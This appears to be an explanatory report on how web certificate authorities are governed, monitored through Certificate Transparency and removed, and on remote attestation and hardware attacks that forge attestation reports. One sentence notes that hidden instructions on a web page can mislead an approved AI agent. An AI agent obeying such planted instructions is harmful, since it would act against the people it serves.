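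Six CAs that had voted no in 2019 voted yes in 2025: Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign. They may have been persuaded because automatic renewal had become much more common by then, largely thanks to Let's Encrypt, and Wilson's schedule gave customers four years to prepare. But the CAs had also learned in 2020 that a no vote might not stop a change, and that a ballot gave them some influence over the dates. We can't tell from the votes alone which reason mattered more.

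### How few independent lists exist

Most software besides the main browsers that has to decide which CAs to trust copies an existing list. In *Tracing Your Roots* (2021), Ma and colleagues collected the root stores of many browsers, operating systems and programming libraries, and found that nearly all came from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. Linux distributions, Android and the programming platform Node.js all drew on Mozilla's list. The copies were often out of date, and some developers had altered theirs in questionable ways.

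That count is out of date because Google has since launched its own program. Four is still a small number, and smaller programs may rely on the large ones. Zotrus (2022), which makes a browser for the Chinese market, considers some applicants without Chinese licences case by case if they have an annual WebTrust audit and a root that Microsoft, Mozilla, Google or Apple has accepted. Cisco also runs a root program. Anyone can write their own list, but a browser that left out a popular CA would show errors on ordinary websites. Adding an unknown CA would do little for its users, since few sites would use a certificate that other browsers reject.

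### Europe's attempt to get a say

All four major programs belong to American organisations, and some European officials and CAs objected to this. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, national supervisors decide which companies may issue qualified certificates, but for years browsers gave these certificates no special treatment. In 2021 the European Commission proposed changing Article 45 of the regulation so that browsers would have to recognise them.

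Supporters argued that legally accountable public authorities should decide who can vouch for European businesses, rather than a few foreign companies with no duty to explain themselves. Qualified CAs already undergo audits and are liable for their mistakes. Google also runs its own CA, so it helps decide which of its competitors can reach Chrome's users.

Mozilla, EFF and several hundred security researchers answered that the proposal would endanger everyone's traffic. If a browser had to trust any CA that a member state approved, a government could press that CA to issue a false certificate for a foreign email service, for example, and use it to read people's messages. Browser makers would normally remove such a CA within days. The critics feared that the law would forbid removing it and stop browsers from imposing security requirements beyond the EU's own.

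The final text, in force since May 2024, still requires browsers to recognise and display qualified certificates, but a browser maker with substantiated security concerns may take precautions against particular certificates. It has to notify the Commission and the national supervisor, who can later ask it to stop. A recital, or explanatory passage, adds that browser makers remain free to choose how they protect encryption and check domain names. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves, so this protection is weaker than the critics wanted.

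ETSI has since described an arrangement in which a website can use an ordinary certificate from a CA in the browser's root store to secure the connection, and a second, qualified certificate, linked to the first, to show who owns the site. European supervisors would decide who can vouch for the owner's name, and the root programs would keep control over who can vouch for the domain. Until a regulator or court has to decide, it may stay unclear whether a browser can insist on this arrangement and refuse to accept a qualified CA for the connection itself.

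## How bad certificates are found and failing authorities removed

If a careless CA issues a certificate for hotel.example to a thief, most travellers' browsers will accept it. The hotel may never find out, because the CA believes it issued the certificate to the domain's owner. Fifteen years ago, such certificates were usually found by luck. Public logs now make them much easier to find, and browser makers have learned to stop trusting a failing CA without breaking the websites that use it.

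### DigiNotar and the case for public logs

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued 531 fraudulent certificates, according to *Blockchain And The Future of the Internet* (2019). One of them covered google.com, and someone used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran. DigiNotar's logs showed requests from roughly 300,000 Iranian IP addresses, according to *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, by the hosting company ITLDC. DigiNotar knew about fraudulent certificates weeks before the public did.

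The fraud came to light because Google, which makes both Gmail and Chrome, had built into Chrome a list of the keys to expect from its own sites. In late August, Chrome warned an Iranian user that something was wrong. Browser makers soon removed DigiNotar's root, and the company filed for bankruptcy in September.

A small hotel's website had no such protection. Browsers later let any website tell them which keys to expect, but a site that made a mistake could lock out its own visitors. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, explains that Google gave up on the feature.

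### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public append-only logs of issued certificates, in which anyone can look for wrong ones. It adds several steps when the hotel applies for a certificate:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a mark that makes browsers reject it. The CA sends this to several logs.
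2. Each log returns a signed receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The receipt gives the time and promises that the log will publish the entry, usually within 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the hotel.
4. The traveller's browser verifies the logs' signatures. It rejects the certificate unless it finds receipts from at least two logs that it recognises.
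5. Monitors, which are services that read every new log entry, can alert the hotel to any certificate for its domain.

The thief's certificate also needs receipts, so the thief must either leave public evidence or use a certificate that browsers reject. The logs do not check whether a certificate is correct. Browser makers also decide which logs to recognise, so CT adds another short list of trusted parties, but outsiders can check a log's work in ways they can't check a CA's.

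They do this with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, here 32 bytes long, that changes if the data changes at all. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one top hash remains, which it signs and publishes. Engineers call this structure a Merkle tree.

In a log with eight entries, let h1 be the hash of entry 1, h12 the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and so on. If the hotel's certificate is entry 3, the log can prove that the entry is there by supplying h4, h12 and h5678. The hotel computes h3 for itself and then works upwards:

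- hash(h3, h4) → h34
- hash(h12, h34) → h1234
- hash(h1234, h5678) → top hash

If the result matches the signed top hash, the certificate is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and it stays small because each extra hash doubles the number of certificates it can cover. A proof for a log of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) certificates needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has added entries without removing or changing old ones. For example, a log might have had four entries yesterday, with the top hash h1234, and have eight today. The log supplies h5678, the hash covering the four new entries, and a monitor combines it with h1234 and checks that the result matches today's top hash. If the log had deleted entry 3, it could not supply a hash that passed this check.

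A dishonest log could still show one tree to monitors and another to everyone else, so outsiders need to compare the top hashes they receive. Browsers rarely ask for an inclusion proof when they load a page, and mostly rely on the receipts. A bad CA would therefore normally need two bad logs to hide a certificate from the public and still have browsers accept it. It is much more likely that a wrong certificate will be in the logs but nobody will check them.

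### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the IP address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up internet addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Fina said it had entered the wrong IP address while testing its systems. The certificates also named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and several unregistered domains.

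All twelve certificates were in public logs, but more than 18 months passed before anyone reported them, in a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Three were still valid. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports sent through its programme for security researchers, and began investigating on 3 September after a message to a CT mailing list.

Cloudflare runs a log itself and offers its customers a monitor, so it should have been among the first to notice. But the monitor didn't send alerts for IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too many names and certificates for its staff to review the alerts by hand, and it hadn't switched them on for all its domains. A hotel with one domain and two or three certificates a year could have checked its alerts much more easily.

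Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Google, Apple and Mozilla did not include Fina in their root stores, but Microsoft did. Within about nine hours of hearing from Cloudflare, Microsoft blocked the certificates but not Fina itself. Fina revoked the last of the certificates the next morning.

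Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most DNS software does not require CT receipts. Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, and that software would have accepted them anyway.

### What usually goes wrong

Break-ins like the one at DigiNotar make up a small part of CA failures. Serrano and colleagues read more than 1,300 reports in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, and excluded those in which the CA was not clearly at fault. They added cases from other public sources, for a total of 379 incidents, nearly all from 2008 to early 2019.

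| Kind of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate fields that broke the rules | 146 | 38.5% |
| Faulty revocation information | 39 | 10.3% |
| Wrong, late or missing audit reports | 25 | 6.6% |
| Possible rogue certificates | 18 | 4.7% |
| Confirmed rogue certificates | 12 | 3.2% |
| Break-ins at a CA or its partners | 11 | 2.9% |

A rogue certificate lets its holder impersonate somebody else's site. Many of the other incidents did little direct harm. Software bugs caused 91 incidents, and in another 69 the CA misunderstood or did not know the rules. In 52 cases, the CA knew the rule and broke it for business reasons or for testing. For example, some CAs put false dates on certificates to get around a ban on an outdated algorithm.

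The number of incidents tripled from 45 in 2016 to 135 in 2017. Serrano and colleagues suggest that this may reflect chronic problems at CAs, but they also credit CT and new programs that check certificates for errors. The second explanation, that more people were checking, fits their data better. Incidents involving badly filled-in fields rose from 15 to 63, and those involving revocation information rose from none to 26, while the study has no confirmed rogue certificates for either year.

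CAs are poor at catching their own mistakes. They disclosed only 67 of the 379 incidents themselves, although the share was rising by the end of the study. *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* presents a public dashboard of 1,690 Bugzilla incidents from 2014 to 2025. It estimates that root programs found 52% of them, automated outside tools 14%, and the CAs themselves 9%. Microsoft, which has the largest root store of the four, had not commented on any of the incidents. A CA trusted only by Microsoft, as Fina was, may therefore get less scrutiny than other CAs.

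Both datasets depend on what people report to Mozilla, so neither can show how often CAs fail without anyone noticing. In *PKI Incident Reporting Trends*, Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of study to 597 Bugzilla reports of incidents up to the end of 2021, and still saw a need for "systematic improvement".

### Why revoking single certificates worked poorly

When a CA discovers a bad certificate, or the hotel reports a stolen private key, the CA can revoke the certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Notifying every browser is difficult. CAs used to publish lists of revoked certificates for browsers to download, or run servers that answered queries about one certificate at a time. The lists grew long, and the queries slowed down browsing and revealed to the CA which websites a person was visiting.

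The queries also often failed to stop attackers. Most browsers loaded the page if the CA didn't answer, because CAs' servers sometimes broke down and requiring an answer would then have blocked many good websites. But a thief who can intercept a traveller's connection to the hotel can usually block the query to the CA too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

CAs can be reluctant to revoke certificates that websites are using. In February 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in its domain checks that affected about three million certificates. According to *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations*, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,706,505 of them by the deadline five days later. It did not revoke another 1,003,596 by then because many were still in use and revoking them could have broken the websites. In 2024 a DigiCert customer asked a court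 to stop the company from revoking certificates. *CA Misissuance* attributes the resulting delays partly to the many DigiCert customers who still replaced certificates by hand.

Browser makers now push revocation information to browsers in advance. Google sends Chrome a selected list called CRLSets. Mozilla uses OneCRL for intermediate certificates and CRLite, a compressed record of revocations, for websites' own certificates. A browser can check these without contacting the CA, so a thief can't defeat the check by blocking a query. For Firefox, CRLite's compression has largely solved the scaling problem that *CertLedger* (2018) blamed for the failure of pushed revocation.

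Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key even when revocation fails. If a thief steals the hotel's key the day after the hotel gets its certificate, the thief could use an 825-day certificate for more than two years. Under the 47-day limit that applies from 2029, the thief would have less than seven weeks. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about six days, and CAs don't have to provide revocation information for certificates this short-lived. Web Bot Auth, the IETF draft protocol that automated clients use to sign their web requests, has no comparable revocation system.

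### Removing an authority that many sites use

A distrust is a root program's decision to stop accepting a CA's certificates. It can end the CA's business, but if the CA is large, an immediate distrust also harms thousands of sites that did nothing wrong. Serrano and colleagues describe root programs as "judge, jury and executioner", but also point out that a browser maker acting alone could lose users to its rivals. A large CA might therefore expect more lenient treatment than a small one.

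Symantec was the first big test of removing a failing authority, as its certificates had recently made up around 30% of those on the web. In March 2017 Google said that Symantec had failed to supervise partner companies, which had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec replied that only 127 certificates were wrong. Google's figure, however, counted certificates that nobody could vouch for, and poor supervision makes it hard to know how many are bad.

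Google and Mozilla agreed to remove Symantec gradually. In April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it rejected the remaining ones from the old system. DigiCert had bought the business in the meantime and issued replacements from its own system. Mozilla postponed its last step by some weeks because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still hadn't switched. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* records that all the major platforms eventually distrusted Symantec. The removal was slow because Symantec was so large, but it still forced many customers to replace certificates early.

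Google handled Entrust with much less disruption. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (June 2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, but those issued by then would work until they expired. Mozilla also decided to stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and Entrust arranged to supply its customers through another CA, SSL.com, as Cloudflare reported. In 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

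The cut-off works because of CT. A distrusted CA could backdate a new certificate, as some CAs had done to evade the algorithm ban, so Chrome reads the date from the logs' receipts, which Entrust could not forge. A website that wanted to apply such a cut-off to an agent operator's credentials would need a similar record of when they were issued, kept by someone other than the issuer.

In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed a misreading of the rules and said that its attempt to fix the problem had led to further "non-security related" errors. Entrust had also been more candid than most CAs. Serrano and colleagues found that it had disclosed six of its eight incidents by early 2019. Outsiders can't inspect most of a CA's work, so one that repeatedly fails to fix small, visible errors gives them little reason to trust the rest, even though removal can look harsh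 when those errors let no attacker in.

Most removals follow this pattern. The WebPKI Observatory counts 16 distrusts, 14 of which involved failures to run a proper compliance operation. The median time from a CA's first recorded incident to its distrust was 3.2 years. In May 2025 Google announced the same treatment for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off at the end of July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) again refers to a pattern of behaviour, over the past year.

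Chrome has since used the method for routine changes too. In July 2026 it removed three DigiCert roots that did not meet its requirement for website certificates to come from dedicated roots. Certificates already issued remained valid until they expired, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal*.

### eMudhra and the limits of a gentle removal

Staged distrust suits a CA that is careless but still controls its keys. In October 2026 a researcher named Wayne showed that eMudhra, an Indian CA, lacked that control. It had generated the private keys of eight intermediate certificates incorrectly, so anyone could work them out from the public certificates. Wayne proved this by signing the message "We have a problem here" with each key. Six of the intermediates were for websites and two were for signing software, according to EconoTimes' *Chrome and Firefox Block eMudhra Certificates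 After Key Flaw* (2026).

*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that the intermediates' keys had been recoverable since April 2025. Firefox and Chrome blocked the intermediates on 17 October 2026, the day Wayne reported the problem to the root programs, and Apple and Microsoft followed on the 19th and 20th. The CT logs contained no certificates from these intermediates during those 18 months. The main browsers would have required a receipt showing that a certificate had been logged, so an attacker couldn't have used a forged one against them.

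Nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against other software. Many programs neither require receipts nor download revocation lists, so they kept trusting the intermediates until the programs were updated. Node.js, the Go programming language and a certificate package widely used in Python all needed new versions. A simple web agent might well use one of these to connect to hotel.example, and would have had less protection than a traveller using a browser.

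Mozilla then removed one of eMudhra's roots, and Chrome was removing one by late October, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Removes eMudhra Root* (2026). This time websites did break, and Firefox users reported that two Indian government sites would not load. Mozilla's public bug report on the case, *eMudhra* (2026), links both complaints to it.

Let's Encrypt would still be the hardest CA to remove, because it issues roughly half of the web's certificates. A cut-off like Entrust's would spare its existing certificates, but they now last 90 days at most, so sites would need to replace them with certificates from other CAs within three months. Automatic renewal makes it easy for one site to switch, but browser makers have never had to find out whether the other CAs could take on that many new customers at once. The threat of removal is therefore very credible against a CA of Entrust's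 size, but much less credible against Let's Encrypt.

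## How remote attestation works and where its proof stops

If agent.example signs its request to the hotel, the hotel can find out whose server sent it, but not what software the server is running. A thief who had broken into the server could sign requests with the same key. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), an IETF draft, therefore recommends supplementing certificates, which establish who the other party is, with attestation, which is meant to establish what it is.

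### Who does what

The IETF's vocabulary for attestation comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334. Suppose agent.example runs its travel agent on a server with an AMD processor, and the hotel wants to know which program is running there. The roles might be:

- **Attester:** the server, which produces signed evidence about itself.
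- **Endorser:** AMD, which vouches that its processors measure software correctly and protect their signing keys.
- **Reference value provider:** whoever supplies the measurements to expect from acceptable software. This could be agent.example itself or an outside auditor.
- **Verifier:** the hotel's traffic-filtering company, which compares the evidence with the expected measurements.
- **Relying party:** the hotel, which receives the verifier's result and decides whether to take the booking.

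One organisation can play several roles. For example, a large booking site might run its own verifier. The verifier uses AMD's root key as its trust anchor, while the hotel uses the verifier's key. Whoever writes the verifier's policy decides which software passes.

The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "background-check model", the server sends its evidence to the hotel, which forwards it to the verifier. In the "passport model", the server sends its evidence to the verifier in advance, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to any hotel it contacts. A passport still works when the verifier is offline, but it may be out of date. A background check gives a fresher result, but as Mihalcea notes, it reveals to the verifier which agents are contacting which sites, and when.

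### Measuring the software

A device measures a program by hashing it. A computer starts in stages, and each stage can hash the next one before running it. For example, the firmware measures the bootloader, which measures the core of the operating system.

Many PCs keep these measurements in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with special registers called PCRs. Software can't simply write a value into a PCR. It can only extend the value that is already there:

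PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. If the register starts at zero, and m1, m2 and m3 are the hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and the operating system, the register goes through these values:

- H(0 ‖ m1) → PCR1
- H(PCR1 ‖ m2) → PCR2
- H(PCR2 ‖ m3) → PCR3

If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the firmware hashes the replacement before starting it, so m2 and every later value are wrong. The replacement can add more measurements, but with a sound hash function it can't feasibly find one that returns the register to the expected value. The computer also keeps a list of the measurements, so the verifier can redo the calculation and see which stage changed.

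Nothing measures the first stage, so the verifier has to trust the maker. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a TPM relies on other components to collect measurements, and will sign false values if those components supply them.

### One exchange between the server and the verifier

AMD's server processors don't need a separate TPM for this. They can measure a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, when it starts. If the travel agent runs in one, the exchange could go like this:

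1. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that it uses only once.
2. The agent's software passes the nonce to the processor, along with a hash of the public key it is using for this connection.
3. The processor puts these into a report with the measurement and its own firmware version, and signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the report and sends the result to the hotel.

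In the notation used for certificates, and leaving out an intermediate certificate, the verifier needs four answers:

- verify(AMD root public key, certificate for this processor's key, signature) → yes
- verify(processor's public key, report, signature) → yes
- nonce in the report = nonce sent → yes
- measurement in the report is a reference value → yes

It should also check that AMD hasn't revoked the key, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the virtual machine isn't in debug mode, which would let the server's owner read its memory.

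Without the nonce, agent.example could save a report from a day when it ran the approved program and resend it after switching programs. But the nonce only proves that the signature is recent. The processor may have measured the program weeks earlier, when the virtual machine started.

### TPMs, servers and phones

The same basic exchange works on other devices, but the reports cover different things.

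| | TPM in a PC | TEE on a server | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the report usually covers | The software that started the PC | The virtual machine's initial contents and the processor's firmware | Whether the phone started an approved operating system, and which app asked |
| Who vouches for the key | The TPM's maker | Intel or AMD | The phone's maker, Google or Apple |
| Who has the device | The user or an employer | A cloud company or the agent's operator | The user |

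A TPM records which software started but does not isolate it from other programs on the PC. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also protects the software while it runs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program. All three encrypt the protected memory, so even the company running the server is not supposed to be able to read it.

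Servers are probably the easiest for a hotel to verify, because an operator can build a virtual machine that contains little besides the travel agent and publish one hash for it. PCs have so many combinations of firmware, drivers and updates that listing every acceptable measurement is much harder. Phone makers avoid some of this difficulty by controlling the operating system, but the attestation report then depends on the operating system to identify the app correctly.

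### What a valid report proves

If every check passes, the hotel has good evidence that a genuine AMD processor started a virtual machine with this hash and signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce.

The hash doesn't show whether the code is any good. To find out, someone has to read the source code, build the program and confirm that it produces the same hash. *RA-WEBs* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that builds a website's program and compares the hashes, but the website has to hand over its code, which many agent companies would refuse to do. The verifier also watches the Certificate Transparency logs, in case the site's owner gets a certificate for a different key and redirects visitors to an unprotected server. No browser could check attestation itself, so the design shows the result in a pop-up window.

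Hidden instructions on a web page can also mislead a program with an approved hash. Mihalcea adds that an agent's operator can change its model, tools or prompt without changing the program that the processor measured. Attestation can cover those too, but the measurement has to include them.

The hotel also doesn't learn who is using the agent, because every customer's requests come with the same valid report. On phones, a fraudster could use a script to tap the screens of many genuine devices. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example from office networks, where a company that wants to admit only its own laptops can't rely on the maker's endorsement, because the maker endorses other customers' laptops too.

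The evidence also covers only one moment. An attacker could take over the agent a second after the processor signs the report. The hotel could ask for a new report before each payment, but, according to Mihalcea, frequent checks only shorten the gap.

Even a fresh attestation report may come from a different machine than the one receiving the data. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying a good server's evidence while the client encrypted its data to a malicious one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. Mihalcea's draft now calls for tying evidence to both the connection and an identifier that the infrastructure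 provider assigns to the machine.

### How to attest without being tracked

An attestation key that belongs to one device can act as a serial number. If a traveller's laptop used the same key on the websites of a hotel, an airline and a newspaper, the three could tell they had the same visitor, even if the traveller deleted all cookies. This matters less for a hosted agent, because many customers share its servers.

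A privacy CA is one solution. The laptop proves to this CA that it has a genuine TPM, using a key that the TPM's maker certified at the factory. The CA then certifies a second key without naming the laptop, and the laptop can get a different key for each website. But the privacy CA could record which keys it certified for which laptop, and hackers or a court might get those records.

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published in 2004, removes the need to trust the CA with this information. It is a kind of group signature, in which any member of a group can sign and the verifier learns only that some member did. An issuer checks once that the device is genuine and gives it a credential for a secret number, f, which the device never reveals. For each report, the device proves that it has a valid credential for some secret, without showing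 the credential or the secret. The issuer can't identify the device from this proof, even with the website's help.

Full anonymity would make it hard for the hotel to limit each device to, say, five bookings a day. DAA therefore also lets a device show a pseudonym for each site. In simplified form:

pseudonym = H(site name)^f

The calculation uses a mathematical group in which recovering f from the result is infeasible. The pseudonym is always the same at hotel.example, but the hotel and the airline can't match the pseudonyms they each see. If someone steals f and publishes it, any site can calculate the pseudonym that f would produce there and block it. If the thief keeps f private, the hotel can still notice a thousand bookings an hour under one pseudonym, but a careful thief would be hard to find.

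Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2024) add a Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) issuer to the roles in the IETF's attestation architecture, in a draft listed in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Verifiers would have to accept the issuer as a trust anchor but wouldn't have to trust it to keep the devices' identities secret.

### Leaked keys from Android phones

For years, Android phones used a simpler method, in which the maker put the same attestation key into a large batch of phones. Google's guidelines suggested at least 100,000 phones per key, so a website could tell only that a phone belonged to the batch.

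However, one leaked key can produce false reports that look as if they came from any phone in the batch, and revoking the key makes the honest owners' phones fail attestation too. Some of these keys have leaked, and people with modified phones have used them to pass checks meant for unmodified ones. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but it helps only if Google learns of the leak and verifiers check the list.

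Birkholz and colleagues explain why factories can be a weak point. If a maker generates a key outside the device and copies it in, the key exists unencrypted at some point, perhaps protected only by a locked door. A device that generates its own key avoids this problem, but the factory still has to make sure it certifies the right public key.

Google changed this design with Android 13, released in 2022. Each new phone had to have its own key and get short-lived certificates for further keys from Google's servers. Google thus acts much like a privacy CA. It says it has divided the work so that the server that recognises the phone doesn't see the keys being certified. Older phones still depend on their factory keys.

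### Keys extracted from servers

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server keys, which were supposed to be harder to steal. The attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Main targets | What the researchers obtained | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with older DDR4 memory | The key that signs a server's attestation reports | Under $1,000 |
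| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | The ability to tamper with protected memory | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, with current DDR5 memory | An Intel-certified key that can approve new attestation keys | Under $1,000 |

The WireTap researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, needed physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted the key within 45 minutes. They could then pass off any computer as genuine SGX hardware. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says the two teams' interposers cost $50 to $1,000.

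WireTap and TEE.fail both exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn to recognise it. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, far less than cloud servers need. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel accepted weaker encryption to raise the limit to 1 TB. They also show that an earlier estimate of the cost of an attack, around $170,000, was far too high.

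Chuang and colleagues took Intel's key from a server with the status "UpToDate", so a verifier would have considered the server fully patched. With the key, they could sign reports for any software on any computer. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors while running the work without protection. On AMD hardware, they extracted a program's signing key from inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key.

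A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen website key. A thief with the hotel's private key can impersonate only the hotel, but a thief with an attestation key can claim to run any program whose hash is public, including every approved travel agent. A verifier that accepts all genuine Intel servers is therefore exposed to the worst-guarded one, much as every website is exposed to the most careless CA. Attestation also has no general equivalent of Certificate Transparency, so a forged report may leave no public trace.

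### Whether the server's owner counts as an attacker

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD gave the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announced no plans for a fix. It had responded the same way in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to an earlier report from a team that included KU Leuven researchers.

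This position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company and trusts that company's physical security. It makes much less sense for the hotel, because if agent.example owns its server, the company whose honesty the hotel wants to check also has physical access to the machine. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects, some of which let anyone with a valid report join, wherever their machine was.

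Vendors can mitigate some attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates from December 2025 against another physical attack, as an extra precaution. But for TEE.fail, Intel told the researchers that a software update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory.

Intel can revoke a key once it knows someone has stolen it. The TEE.fail team had built a bot that issued false reports signed with a genuine key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject these reports once they had downloaded the new list. The sample verification tool that came with the bot used an old copy and kept accepting them. A criminal would be unlikely to publish such a bot, so Intel might not learn that a key had been stolen and needed revoking.

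Another attack, published in September 2026, doesn't steal a key, so revoking stolen keys doesn't address it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes a server lose selected writes to its memory. On Intel TDX, they used it to replace the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. Intel's genuine firmware then signed the false measurement. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading its data.

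Other recent attacks require no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which could read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, and which worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. Another attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, *Mior* (2026), also forges valid reports using software alone. The attacker has to control the server's system software. A cloud company or an operator with its own server has that control, but an ordinary cloud customer doesn't. TEEs are explicitly meant to withstand such an attacker.

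Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went further and extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation keys, again with software alone. AMD had designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger reports from newer versions. The processor starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly to get a seed for each version's key:

H(seed for version v) → seed for version v − 1

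An attacker who has the seed for firmware version 5 can calculate the seed for version 4, but can't reverse the hash to get the seed for version 6. Shen and Qin bypassed this protection by extracting the root secret from EPYC Milan chips, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They could then forge reports for any firmware version. AMD's internal expert saw no need for action because the attack starts with a flaw in old firmware that AMD had already disclosed. This reply is weak because AMD introduced the versioned keys precisely to protect newer reports from attackers who control old firmware.

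Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, some projects began to check where a machine was, for example by asking for proof that it was in a known cloud company's data centre. Others planned to accept only particular processors. These checks make physical attacks harder, although De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a rogue technician could still install an interposer, or someone could add one before delivery. The location checks also make the cloud company a trust anchor alongside Intel or AMD, even though TEEs were meant to remove the need to trust it. A student who ran an honest AI travel agent on her own server would fail the location check, even with a genuine processor and approved code.

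## Who controls attestation on phones and in browsers

A new CA has to persuade Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla to accept it, which is slow but possible for an outsider. Attestation on phones has no comparable process. Apple makes the iPhone, decides which operating system it may run and signs its attestations. Google doesn't make most Android phones, but it has nearly as much control over them through Play Integrity, a service app developers use to check whether a phone meets Google's requirements.

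| | Website certificates | Play Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches | Many CAs, most of them separate from the browser makers | Google |
| Who writes the rules | The CA/Browser Forum and the root programs | Google |
| Who does the checking | The visitor's browser | Google's servers |
| How a newcomer gets in | By applying to each root program, with audits and a public discussion | By licensing Google's software and having Google certify the phone |
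| What outsiders can inspect | Public logs and incident reports | No public record of the verdicts |

### What Play Integrity checks

Google introduced Play Integrity in 2022 to replace an older service, SafetyNet, which it shut down in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, describe how it works. If the hotel had an Android app, a booking could go like this:

1. The app asks for a token and supplies a hash of the booking, so that nobody can reuse the token for a different one.
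2. Google's software on the phone collects evidence and sends it to Google's servers.
3. The servers assess the evidence and return a signed, encrypted token with verdicts about the app, the phone and the user.
4. The app passes the token to the hotel's server, which reads the verdicts and accepts or refuses the booking.

The hotel gets Google's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. One verdict covers whether the app is an unaltered copy from Google's store. Another can warn that a different app is capturing the screen, which might also catch some AI agents that work by reading it. The verdict on the phone has three levels:

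- **Basic:** the phone passes some loose checks, which a phone with an uncertified operating system can also do.
- **Device:** the phone runs a version of Android that Google has certified.
- **Strong:** the phone's hardware also proves this and, on Android 13 or later, the phone has had a security update in the past year.

The developers of GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android built for privacy and security, say that Google is gradually requiring hardware proof for the device level too (quoted in Tsai 2026, *Attestation News*). That will make it harder to pass off a modified phone as a certified one.

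### Independent Android systems

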